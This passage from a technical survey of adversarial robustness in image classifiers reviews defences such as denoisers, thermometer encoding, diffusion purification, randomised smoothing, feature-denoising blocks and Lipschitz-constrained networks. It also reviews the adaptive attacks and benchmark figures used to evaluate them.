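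The attack used standard projected gradient descent. This works because the denoiser is an ordinary network without randomness, so the denoiser and classifier can be attacked as one longer network. Athalye and Carlini argue that resistance to oblivious attacks has little practical value because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place.

A related denoiser won a public competition in 2017, ahead of 106 other teams. Its loss compared representations at the last convolutional layer instead of the logits. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) re-tested the winning entry against the competition's five strongest attacks, counting an image as correct only if the defence classified all five attacked versions correctly. Its accuracy was 0.04%, or 13.4% without the two attacks that harmed it most.

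These attacks had a budget of 32, twice the largest used to train the denoiser. The larger budget alone does not explain the result, because a ResNet-152 that Xie and colleagues had adversarially trained with a budget of 16 scored 43.1% in the same test. The denoiser failed to generalise even to these attacks, which were designed without knowledge of its details.

### Changing how the image is encoded

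A defender can also change the numbers that represent each pixel. Thermometer encoding, which Buckman, Roy, Raffel and Goodfellow proposed in 2018, replaces each pixel value with a list of zeros and ones, in which each entry is 1 if the value exceeds that entry's threshold. With thresholds at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, a value of 0.55 becomes six ones followed by four zeros, and raising the value by 0.03 leaves the list unchanged.

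The encoding is meant to break the near-linear response that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples, but it doesn't guarantee a smaller response to a coordinated change. If an attacker raises every value by 0.03, about 30% of evenly spread pixel values cross a threshold. If the next layer gives every entry the same weight, each crossing has the effect of a rise of 0.1, so the average effect is still 0.03. A network can learn unequal weights and respond differently.

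The thresholds do obstruct gradient attacks. A tiny change in a pixel leaves the encoded values unchanged, except exactly at a threshold, so the derivative is almost always zero. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which avoids such obstacles by running the real defence to compute the output but substituting a smooth function to compute derivatives. For thermometer encoding, a gentle ramp can replace each threshold. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) lists thermometer encoding among the defences that have proved vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

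The approximation works best when the substitute behaves like the real defence. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), blurring and JPEG compression leave an image nearly unchanged, so an attacker can ignore them when computing derivatives. Ignoring the defence is much less effective against purifiers based on diffusion models, which noticeably alter even clean images.

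### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, use such a model to clean attacked images. Their method, DiffPure, first mixes the attacked image x' with random noise z:

x_t = √α · x' + √(1 − α) · z

The model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. For CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9, so the noise in each pixel value is roughly five times as strong as a perturbation with a budget of 8.

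Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much destroys the content that determines the label. The method does not depend on a particular attack or classifier because the diffusion model is trained only on ordinary images.

The first results were very good. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, accuracy under attack was 70.6%, compared with 65.2% for the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. On ImageNet with a budget of 4, a ResNet-50 with DiffPure scored 40.9%. But accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell to 39.9% when the researchers removed the noise with a deterministic procedure instead of a random one, although clean accuracy rose slightly. Much of the apparent protection therefore came from randomness, which was an early sign of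 a problem.

### Later evaluations of diffusion purification

An adaptive attack on DiffPure must compute derivatives through a long series of denoising steps, and storing every step takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues used an approximation called the adjoint method. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed the derivatives directly through a shortened version of the process. Under projected gradient descent, accuracy was 74.4% with the adjoint method and 46.8% with the direct method, so more than a third of the accuracy measured with the adjoint method was due to poor gradients.

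*ADBM* (2024) and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) avoided the approximation by recomputing intermediate steps when needed. They reported accuracies of 45.8% and 45.7%, close to Lee and Kim's figure. *DiffAttack* (2023) had reported a similar 46.9%, but accuracy was 55.5% when Du and colleagues re-tested that attack with fresh noise, which suggests that some of its successes had depended on favourable random noise.

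Because of the noise, evaluators have to decide what counts as a correct answer. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of the purified versions of an attacked image. It will probably be right on a single try, and a majority vote over ten tries will almost certainly be right, but the chance that all ten are right is only 35%. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly needs only one wrong answer. The table shows how much the definition of a correct answer affects the results for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8.

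| Evaluation | An attacked image counts as correct if | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | One purified copy is right | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | One purified copy is right | 46.8% |
| Du and colleagues | One purified copy is right | 45.7% |
| Du and colleagues | The average over 50 copies is right | 42.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | The majority vote over 10 copies is right | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues | All 10 copies are right | 17.2% |

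Kassis and colleagues used a larger classifier than the others, so small differences between rows mean little. The estimates for a single copy have changed little since 2023 and are well below the 73.7% that Fort and Lakshminarayanan give for the leading adversarially trained network at the same budget. On ImageNet, Du and colleagues measured 22% for a ResNet-50, about half the original figure, but they tested only 100 images.

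Other kinds of perturbation do more damage. Kassis and colleagues replaced the per-pixel limit with a limit on perceived difference and searched for smooth changes that spread over neighbouring pixels. Accuracy with DiffPure fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with majority voting. *TARO* (2026) also reports 0% for two standard diffusion purifiers under this attack. The attack may change individual pixels by more than 8, so these results are not directly comparable with those in the table.

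Even recent accuracy figures may be too high if the attack stops early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers on images of web pages shown to AI agents. Continuing the attack on 20 pages lowered accuracy by a further 15 percentage points for one purifier and 2.5 for another.

### Where the protection comes from

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved attacked images farther from the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the average Euclidean distance from the clean image was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after it. The purified images also resembled the clean ones less than the attacked images did, by a standard measure of visual similarity.

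The reason is that purification changes an image in two ways. If the noise is fixed, the purifier is an ordinary function g, and for a small perturbation δ

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + J δ

where J is the purifier's Jacobian. The change from x to g(x) is large, but it also happens to clean images, and the classifier mostly tolerates it. The attack contributes only J δ. When Liu and Wei purified many slightly different versions of the same image with the same noise, the typical distance from their centre shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. The purifier therefore has a gain of about a quarter for typical small changes, even though it moves the whole image a long way.

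The researchers then attacked a purifier whose random noise was known to the attacker. Accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 71.9% when the noise differed between the attack and the test. A real attacker would not usually know the noise, so the lower figure is more useful for understanding the mechanism than for judging practical security. It separates the protection gained by shrinking the perturbation from that gained by hiding the right direction from the attacker. Perturbations made for two different draws of noise had a cosine similarity of only 0.08.

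The shrinkage predicts the rest of the protection fairly well. As Liu and Wei added more noise, the gain fell from 0.55 to 0.20 and accuracy with known noise rose from 0.1% to 35.3%. They estimated this accuracy from the purifier's average gain and the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on each image. For the main purifier, the estimate was 26.0%, close to the measured 23.7%.

A gain of 0.23 reduces a budget of 8 to the equivalent of about 1.8. Without a purifier, the normally trained CIFAR-10 network of Crawford and colleagues was 66.5% accurate at a budget of 1 and 3.7% accurate at a budget of 3, so an accuracy of 23.7% is about as expected. As with the pixel-guided denoiser, the remaining perturbation is small but often still large enough to cause a misclassification.

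The gain also depends on the perturbation's direction. Liu and Wei's analysis suggests that a diffusion model strongly shrinks changes that take an image away from the range of natural pictures but largely preserves changes within that range. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* maps how purifiers respond to local changes and finds that they rarely restore the original response and more often suppress the perturbation or change its direction.

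### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing uses noise to give a guarantee that no attack can break. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the winning class has a probability of at least p, where p is above 50%, the label cannot change under any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

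R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. The guarantee also applies to adaptive attacks, because the proof does not depend on how the attacker finds the perturbation.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images, which makes p small. Denoised smoothing, introduced by Salman and colleagues (2020), therefore passes the noisy image through a denoiser before classifying it. The classifier needs no retraining, and the guarantee covers the denoiser and classifier together because the noise is added before both. According to Liu and Wei, Carlini and colleagues later used a diffusion model as the denoiser and obtained non-trivial guarantees.

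Researchers report the result as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system labels correctly with an R of at least a given length. Apart from a small chance of statistical error, no attack within that length can reduce accuracy below this share. Because the system estimates p by sampling, certifying a large R requires many copies. At 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.25, the system can certify an R of about 0.37 if 100 copies all receive the same label, and about 0.80 if 10,000 do.

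An R of 0.80 is not directly comparable with a budget of 8/255, because R limits the overall length of the perturbation and the budget limits the change to each value. If a perturbation changes every value of a 32 × 32 colour image equally, the guarantee covers changes of up to about 3.7 per value on the 0–255 scale. For a 224 × 224 photograph, this falls to about 0.5. Kassis and colleagues object that such guarantees require thousands of copies per image and do not cover longer perturbations that people still cannot see.

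Smoothing works because averaging over noise limits how much a perturbation can change the output. With σ = 0.25, the probability of any class can change by at most about 1.6 per unit of the perturbation's Euclidean length, so a perturbation of length 0.1 can change it by at most about 0.16. This bound holds for any classifier, however strongly its layers amplify a deviation, whereas the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants gives no useful limit for an ordinary deep network.

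### What cleaning says about the two accounts

Liao and colleagues treat the failure of the pixel-guided denoiser as evidence of error amplification. The encoding account predicts the same failure if the remaining perturbation still carries misleading evidence. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, the attacker moves a faint pattern in a cat picture from 0.01 to −0.02. Removing 62% of this change leaves the pattern at about −0.001. The score is then about −0.3, so the classifier still labels the picture "dog", even though it measures the pattern correctly.

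The autoencoder's results fit the encoding account somewhat better. Removing fine detail greatly improved accuracy on attacked images but lowered clean accuracy from 76.7% to 58.3%, as one would expect if Inception v3 relied on fine patterns that are useful in ordinary photographs and easy for an attacker to change. But the autoencoder also blurred details that people use, so the drop in clean accuracy does not show how much of the useful detail it removed was non-robust.

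Non-robust features could also explain why diffusion purification leaves so much of the problem unsolved. At the noise level used for CIFAR-10, the noise is much stronger than the perturbation in any one pixel value. But if the faint pattern is an average over 2,500 values, the noise in that average is 50 times smaller, and the attacker's change to the average is about nine times as large as that noise. The noisy image then still contains clear evidence of a dog-like pattern, and a diffusion model that has learned what dogs look like may keep it.

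The logit-guided denoiser shows that correcting a small part of the deviation can restore the label even as the image as a whole gets noisier. This is strong evidence that the classifier's gain depends on direction, which both accounts accept. The denoiser's collapse under adaptive attack doesn't favour either account, because that attack targeted a different function. The denoiser adds layers in front of the classifier, and those layers can pass on or even create directions of high gain.

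Liu and Wei's prediction shows the limits of this kind of evidence especially clearly. It depends only on the purifier's gain and the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on each image, not on how the classifier's layers make it sensitive to perturbations. Two classifiers with the same sensitivity would benefit equally from purification, even if one had misleading early features and the other had excessive gain in its last layers.

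## Reducing the disturbance inside the network

A denoiser in front of a classifier works on pixels, where an adversarial perturbation is faint and easy to confuse with texture. The disturbance can be obvious in the hidden layers. Xie and colleagues compared feature maps, the outputs of single channels laid out as images, from the middle of a ResNet-50. For a clean photograph, strong activations appeared mainly on the informative parts of the picture, but after an attack with a budget of 16, they also appeared in regions with no relevant content. Xie and colleagues called this "feature noise" and designed a block of layers to remove it.

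### The denoising block

The block starts by averaging over all positions of the representation, an operation called non-local means:

y_i = (1 / C(x)) · Σ_j f(x_i, x_j) · x_j

Here x_i is the list of channel values at position i, the sum runs over every position j, f sets the weight of each position, and C(x) normalises the result. In the most accurate version,

f(x_i, x_j) = exp(θ(x_i)ᵀ φ(x_j) / √d)

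where θ and φ are learned linear maps, d is the number of channels and C(x) is the sum of the weights. This is the same calculation as attention in a transformer. If the learned weights favour similar positions, a patch of grass becomes an average over the patches that resemble it.

Averaging reduces disturbances that vary from place to place. For example, an attack might change one channel by 0.2 at each of 100 similar positions. If the signs are random and the weights equal, the average moves by only about 0.02, but if all the signs are the same, it moves by 0.2. An attacker who knows about the block can therefore look for coordinated changes, or for changes that alter the weights.

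A 1×1 convolution then multiplies the averaged channel values at each position by a learned matrix W, and a residual connection adds the original input:

z_i = x_i + W y_i

The noisy input passes through in full. If W leaves the average unchanged, a signal of size 1 with a random deviation of 0.2 becomes a signal of size 2 with a deviation of about 0.2. The relative perturbation falls from 20% to about 10% because the block has doubled the signal. Xie and colleagues' pictures of cleaned feature maps show the output of the averaging step alone, so the next layer's input may be noisier than the maps shown.

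### How much the blocks add

Xie and colleagues added a block at the end of each of the four stages of a ResNet-152 and trained the whole network adversarially on ImageNet. The training attack took 30 steps towards a random target class, with a perturbation budget of 16. The test attacks were of the same kind and computed gradients through the added blocks, so they fully accounted for the defence.

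| Adversarially trained network | Clean | 10 attack steps | 2,000 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with four blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The best earlier result against a 10-step attack was 27.9%, from an Inception v3. Most of the improvement over it therefore came from the larger network and better adversarial training, and the blocks contributed about 3 percentage points.

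Clean accuracy rose by 3 points as well. As a share of clean accuracy, accuracy under attack rose only from 84% to 85% at 10 steps and from 63% to 65% at 2,000. Much of the benefit may therefore be that the network classifies better in general after adversarial training. With ordinary training, the blocks made no significant difference to clean accuracy. This fits the idea that they remove noise that only attacks produce, but they could instead be making a difficult training task easier to learn.

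To check whether the extra layers alone explained the gain, Xie and colleagues tested a "null" block that kept the 1×1 convolution and the residual connection but did no averaging. Under attacks of up to 100 steps, it did worse than every denoising version, including those with simple 3×3 mean and median filters. So the averaging itself helps, but it also depends on the rest of the block. Without the 1×1 convolution, accuracy fell from 55.7% to 52.1% under 10-step attacks and from 45.5% to 36.8% under 100-step attacks. Without the residual connection, the network did not train.

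Xie and colleagues also evaluated the blocks with the test that the 2017 competition winner had failed, in which a network must correctly classify all five attacked versions of an image. The next table shows the results.

| Addition to the ResNet-152 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Four null blocks | 44.1% |
| Four blocks with local filters | 43.6–44.4% |
| Four blocks with non-local means | 46.4% |
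| A non-local block after every residual block | 49.5% |

Local filters did no better than the null block here, so averaging over the whole image seems to matter more against these attacks. A ResNet-152 has 50 residual blocks, so the model in the last row has many more added layers than the others. There was no test with 50 null blocks, so the gain from 46.4% to 49.5% could come partly from the added capacity.

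These experiments measure accuracy, so they do not show that the deviation shrank. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that feature noise is hard to compare between networks, because adding a block and retraining changes the size and distribution of all the features. Dividing the noise by the size of the clean representation would correct for scale but not for the other changes.

The experiments also do not show where in the network the weakness is. The main network has blocks at four depths, and Xie and colleagues did not test each depth separately, so the gain could come from the first block, the last or all of them together. They trained every layer along with the blocks, and early layers had to change for a network to become robust in the block-retraining experiments, so some of the gain might come from early layers that adapted to the new blocks. Inserting a block at a single depth and freezing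 the layers before it would separate these effects.

### Penalties on each layer's gain

A denoising block suppresses some disturbances but sets no upper limit on how much a disturbance can grow. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that attention has no finite Lipschitz constant because its input determines both the values being averaged and their weights. Limiting the gain of every layer is a more direct remedy.

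Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, keep each weight matrix W close to orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input and leaves all distances unchanged, so all its singular values are 1. During training, the method adds a penalty to the loss:

R(W) = (β / 2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The double bars stand for the norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared entries, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Each singular value σ contributes (σ² − 1)² to the squared norm. A direction with a gain of 2 contributes 9, one with a gain of 1.1 contributes about 0.04, and one that the matrix removes contributes 1.

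Cisse and colleagues report that their networks matched the best accuracies of the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of house-number images, and were more robust than ordinary versions of the same networks. However, a penalty encourages a low gain without guaranteeing it. Brau and colleagues note that only a few correction steps are practical after each weight update, so the matrices are only nearly orthogonal. If 50 layers each had a maximum gain of 1.05, the product bound on their combined gain would still be about 11.

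*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) raises two further objections. Parseval networks do not account for the gain of batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel, so they do not control the gain of a network that contains them. The penalty also discourages a matrix from discarding unneeded information, including directions that only an attacker would use. A low gain does not by itself make a network robust. Dividing all the logits by 10 reduces the gain tenfold, but the margins shrink by the same factor and the labels stay the same.

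### Rounding the activations

Rounding can erase a small deviation. If a layer rounds its outputs to whole numbers, a clean value of 2.1 and a perturbed value of 2.3 both become 2. But a perturbed value of 2.6 becomes 3, so rounding doubles that deviation from 0.5 to 1. The method therefore needs deviations that are small compared with the rounding step, and most values must lie away from the thresholds, as the zeros produced by ReLU do. For values spread evenly between thresholds, rounding leaves the average deviation unchanged, as thermometer encoding does.

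Engineers round activations so that networks take less computation to run. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) found that ordinary rounding made a Wide ResNet much less robust, and attributed this to the network amplifying the perturbation. It proposed a penalty that keeps each layer's Lipschitz constant at or below 1, so that the perturbation stays small enough for rounding to help. With the penalty, rounding improved robustness, especially when each activation had only one bit.

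The amplification account predicts this result, since rounding hurt or helped depending on the gain of the layers. Rounding can also obstruct gradient attacks, but that explanation is less likely here because the pattern was the same for attacks with and without full knowledge of the network.

### Networks that cannot enlarge a deviation

Newer designs guarantee the limit by building layers whose gain cannot exceed 1. One method learns an unrestricted matrix θ and computes the layer's weights as

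W = exp(θ − θᵀ)

where exp is the matrix exponential. The result is always orthogonal. With two channels, for example, it is a rotation by an angle that training can choose freely.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built the largest such networks so far, with up to two billion parameters. Their optimiser moves the weights directly along the set of orthogonal matrices. This also involves a matrix exponential, but each update is small, so the first few terms of the series approximate it well with much less computation. They prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero weight of 1 or −1. Such a kernel just shifts the image, so they replaced convolutions with one-position shifts of some channels and orthogonal matrices that mix channels. The network takes the absolute value of some channels instead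 of using ReLU, which also has a gain of at most 1.

With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound that was too loose to be useful for AlexNet becomes practical: no perturbation shorter than the margin divided by √2 can change the label. Computing this guarantee takes one run of the network, whereas randomised smoothing needs runs on thousands of noisy copies of the input. Brau and colleagues compare such a network with an ordinary one on a single CIFAR-10 image. A ResNet-56 gave the image a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, a slope of roughly 146 per unit of length. The network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 gave it a margin of only 0.34, but that margin could fall by at most 1.41 per unit, which guaranteed the label within a radius of about 0.24.

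The table shows results from Hu and colleagues on CIFAR-10. AOL is an earlier design with the same kind of guarantee.

| Network | Generated training images | Clean | Certified, radius 0.14 | Certified, radius 0.28 | Certified, radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 136 million parameters | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
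| LipNeXt, 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without extra images, the networks trade clean accuracy against guarantees at larger radii. Adding images from a diffusion model improves both, and the largest network comes within about 2 points of an ordinary Wide ResNet's 94.8% accuracy. A network therefore does not need high gain to classify CIFAR-10 accurately.

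The loss of clean accuracy is much larger on ImageNet. The two-billion-parameter network has a clean accuracy of 57.0%, compared with about 76.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 0.14. A version trained for a radius of 1 has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%. Clean accuracy in Hu and colleagues' experiments was still rising with network size, so part of the gap may come from limited scale and training methods rather than the gain limit itself.

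The guaranteed radii are also small. Spread evenly over a 32 × 32 colour image, a perturbation of length 0.42 changes each value by about 2 on the 0–255 scale, compared with the usual limit of 8. The certified accuracy of 55.8% is far below the 85.0% that *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust networks by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists for an adversarially trained network under attacks of length up to 0.5. However, a stronger attack could lower the 85.0%, whereas no attack within the guaranteed radius can lower the certified figure.

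That guarantee assumes a correct Lipschitz constant. A common method for calculating a layer's maximum gain approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one certification program that found exploitable errors of this general kind. They also note that because LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic, its limit depends on the accuracy of the whole calculation.

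No layer in these networks can amplify a perturbation, so one of length 0.42 causes a deviation of at most 0.42 at every layer. Yet more than a third of CIFAR-10 images are classified correctly on clean input but not certified at that radius. Some of these images would probably survive an actual attack, since the guarantee is conservative. For the rest, the margin is so small that the deviation can overcome it without growing. Preventing growth therefore helps only if training also puts enough distance between the classes.

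### Training against disturbances in hidden layers

Adversarial training can also perturb a hidden representation. If g stands for the layers after layer l, the training problem becomes

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ_l of L(g(f_l(x) + δ_l), y) ]

where θ now stands for the network's weights and δ_l is a small change to the output of layer l. The attack no longer has to find pixel values that produce this change, so the later layers face disturbances that the early layers might never pass on.

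*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that networks trained against perturbed images were still very vulnerable to perturbations injected at hidden layers. Training them further against these hidden-layer perturbations made them more robust to attacks on the image. In late 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* reported that the resulting CIFAR-10 network had 49.1% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8, compared with 44.0% for the same architecture trained with Mądry and colleagues' method.

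Sensitive later layers can therefore make a network more vulnerable even when its early layers have already had adversarial training. This is consistent with the failure of late-layer retraining in Siddiqui and Breuel's networks, because the early layers there had ordinary training and let much larger disturbances through. The gain is modest, and hidden-layer perturbations were not the only way to improve on the earlier result. Another network of the same architecture reached 53.1% with a different loss and perturbations of the image alone.

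A hidden layer can be vulnerable without being the source of the error. The size limit on δ_l is somewhat arbitrary because representations have no natural scale, and δ_l can point in directions that no small change to the image would produce. A fairer test would limit δ_l to deviations that permitted pixel changes can cause.

*Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) perturbs the image and hidden layers together, using a single gradient step. In a toy problem with one robust and one non-robust feature, the paper compared the resulting decision boundary with those from ordinary training and one-step adversarial training. It concluded that the image and hidden-layer perturbations reinforce each other. This makes it hard to attribute the benefit to a particular depth.

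Later work has not settled on a best layer either. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) applied the idea to ImageNet and to language tasks, and chose the layer by trying different ones and comparing accuracy on clean and attacked inputs. The study also included random hidden-layer perturbations of the same size as a control, which can separate the benefit of resisting the worst direction from the benefit of tolerating noise in general.

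### Current robust accuracies

Adversarial training of the whole network still gives the highest accuracies under attack. The table lists the top entries in the ranking by Croce and colleagues, with per-pixel perturbation limits on the 0–255 scale.

| Images | Budget | Leading network | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
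| ImageNet | 4 | Swin-L, a vision transformer | 78.6% | 59.7% |

The CIFAR-10 record was set in 2024 by a network that *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks first. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust networks in this category, none published after 2024. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still gave about 74% as the best result. They report that the network behind it was trained with 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A trend fitted to such networks levels off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many.

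None of the leading networks in Croce and colleagues' ranking uses Xie and colleagues' denoising blocks, although the ranking's rules would not exclude them. The rules generally exclude defences that use randomness, run an optimisation loop or have zero gradients, which would rule out most diffusion purifiers and plain rounding. The leading ImageNet network does contain attention, which computes a similar weighted average, but as a standard part of its architecture.

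Among the top-ranked entries, MeanSparse is the most similar to feature denoising. After training, it suppresses small variations of each feature around its average. It ranks second on CIFAR-10 and third on ImageNet, but in both cases the same network ranks higher without it. Accuracy under attack is 73.1% with MeanSparse and 73.7% without it on CIFAR-10, and 58.9% with it and 59.6% without it on ImageNet. On another CIFAR-10 network, accuracy is 68.9% with it and 71.1% without it. MeanSparse's high rank therefore reflects the adversarial training of the underlying networks.

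Researchers are still testing changes to hidden features on smaller networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a module that strengthens some activations and weakens others. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the module raised a combined measure of accuracy under several attacks by 4.99% on CIFAR-10, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. Like the denoising blocks, the module supplements adversarial training. It is not yet known whether such gains persist in networks as large and as heavily trained as the current leaders.
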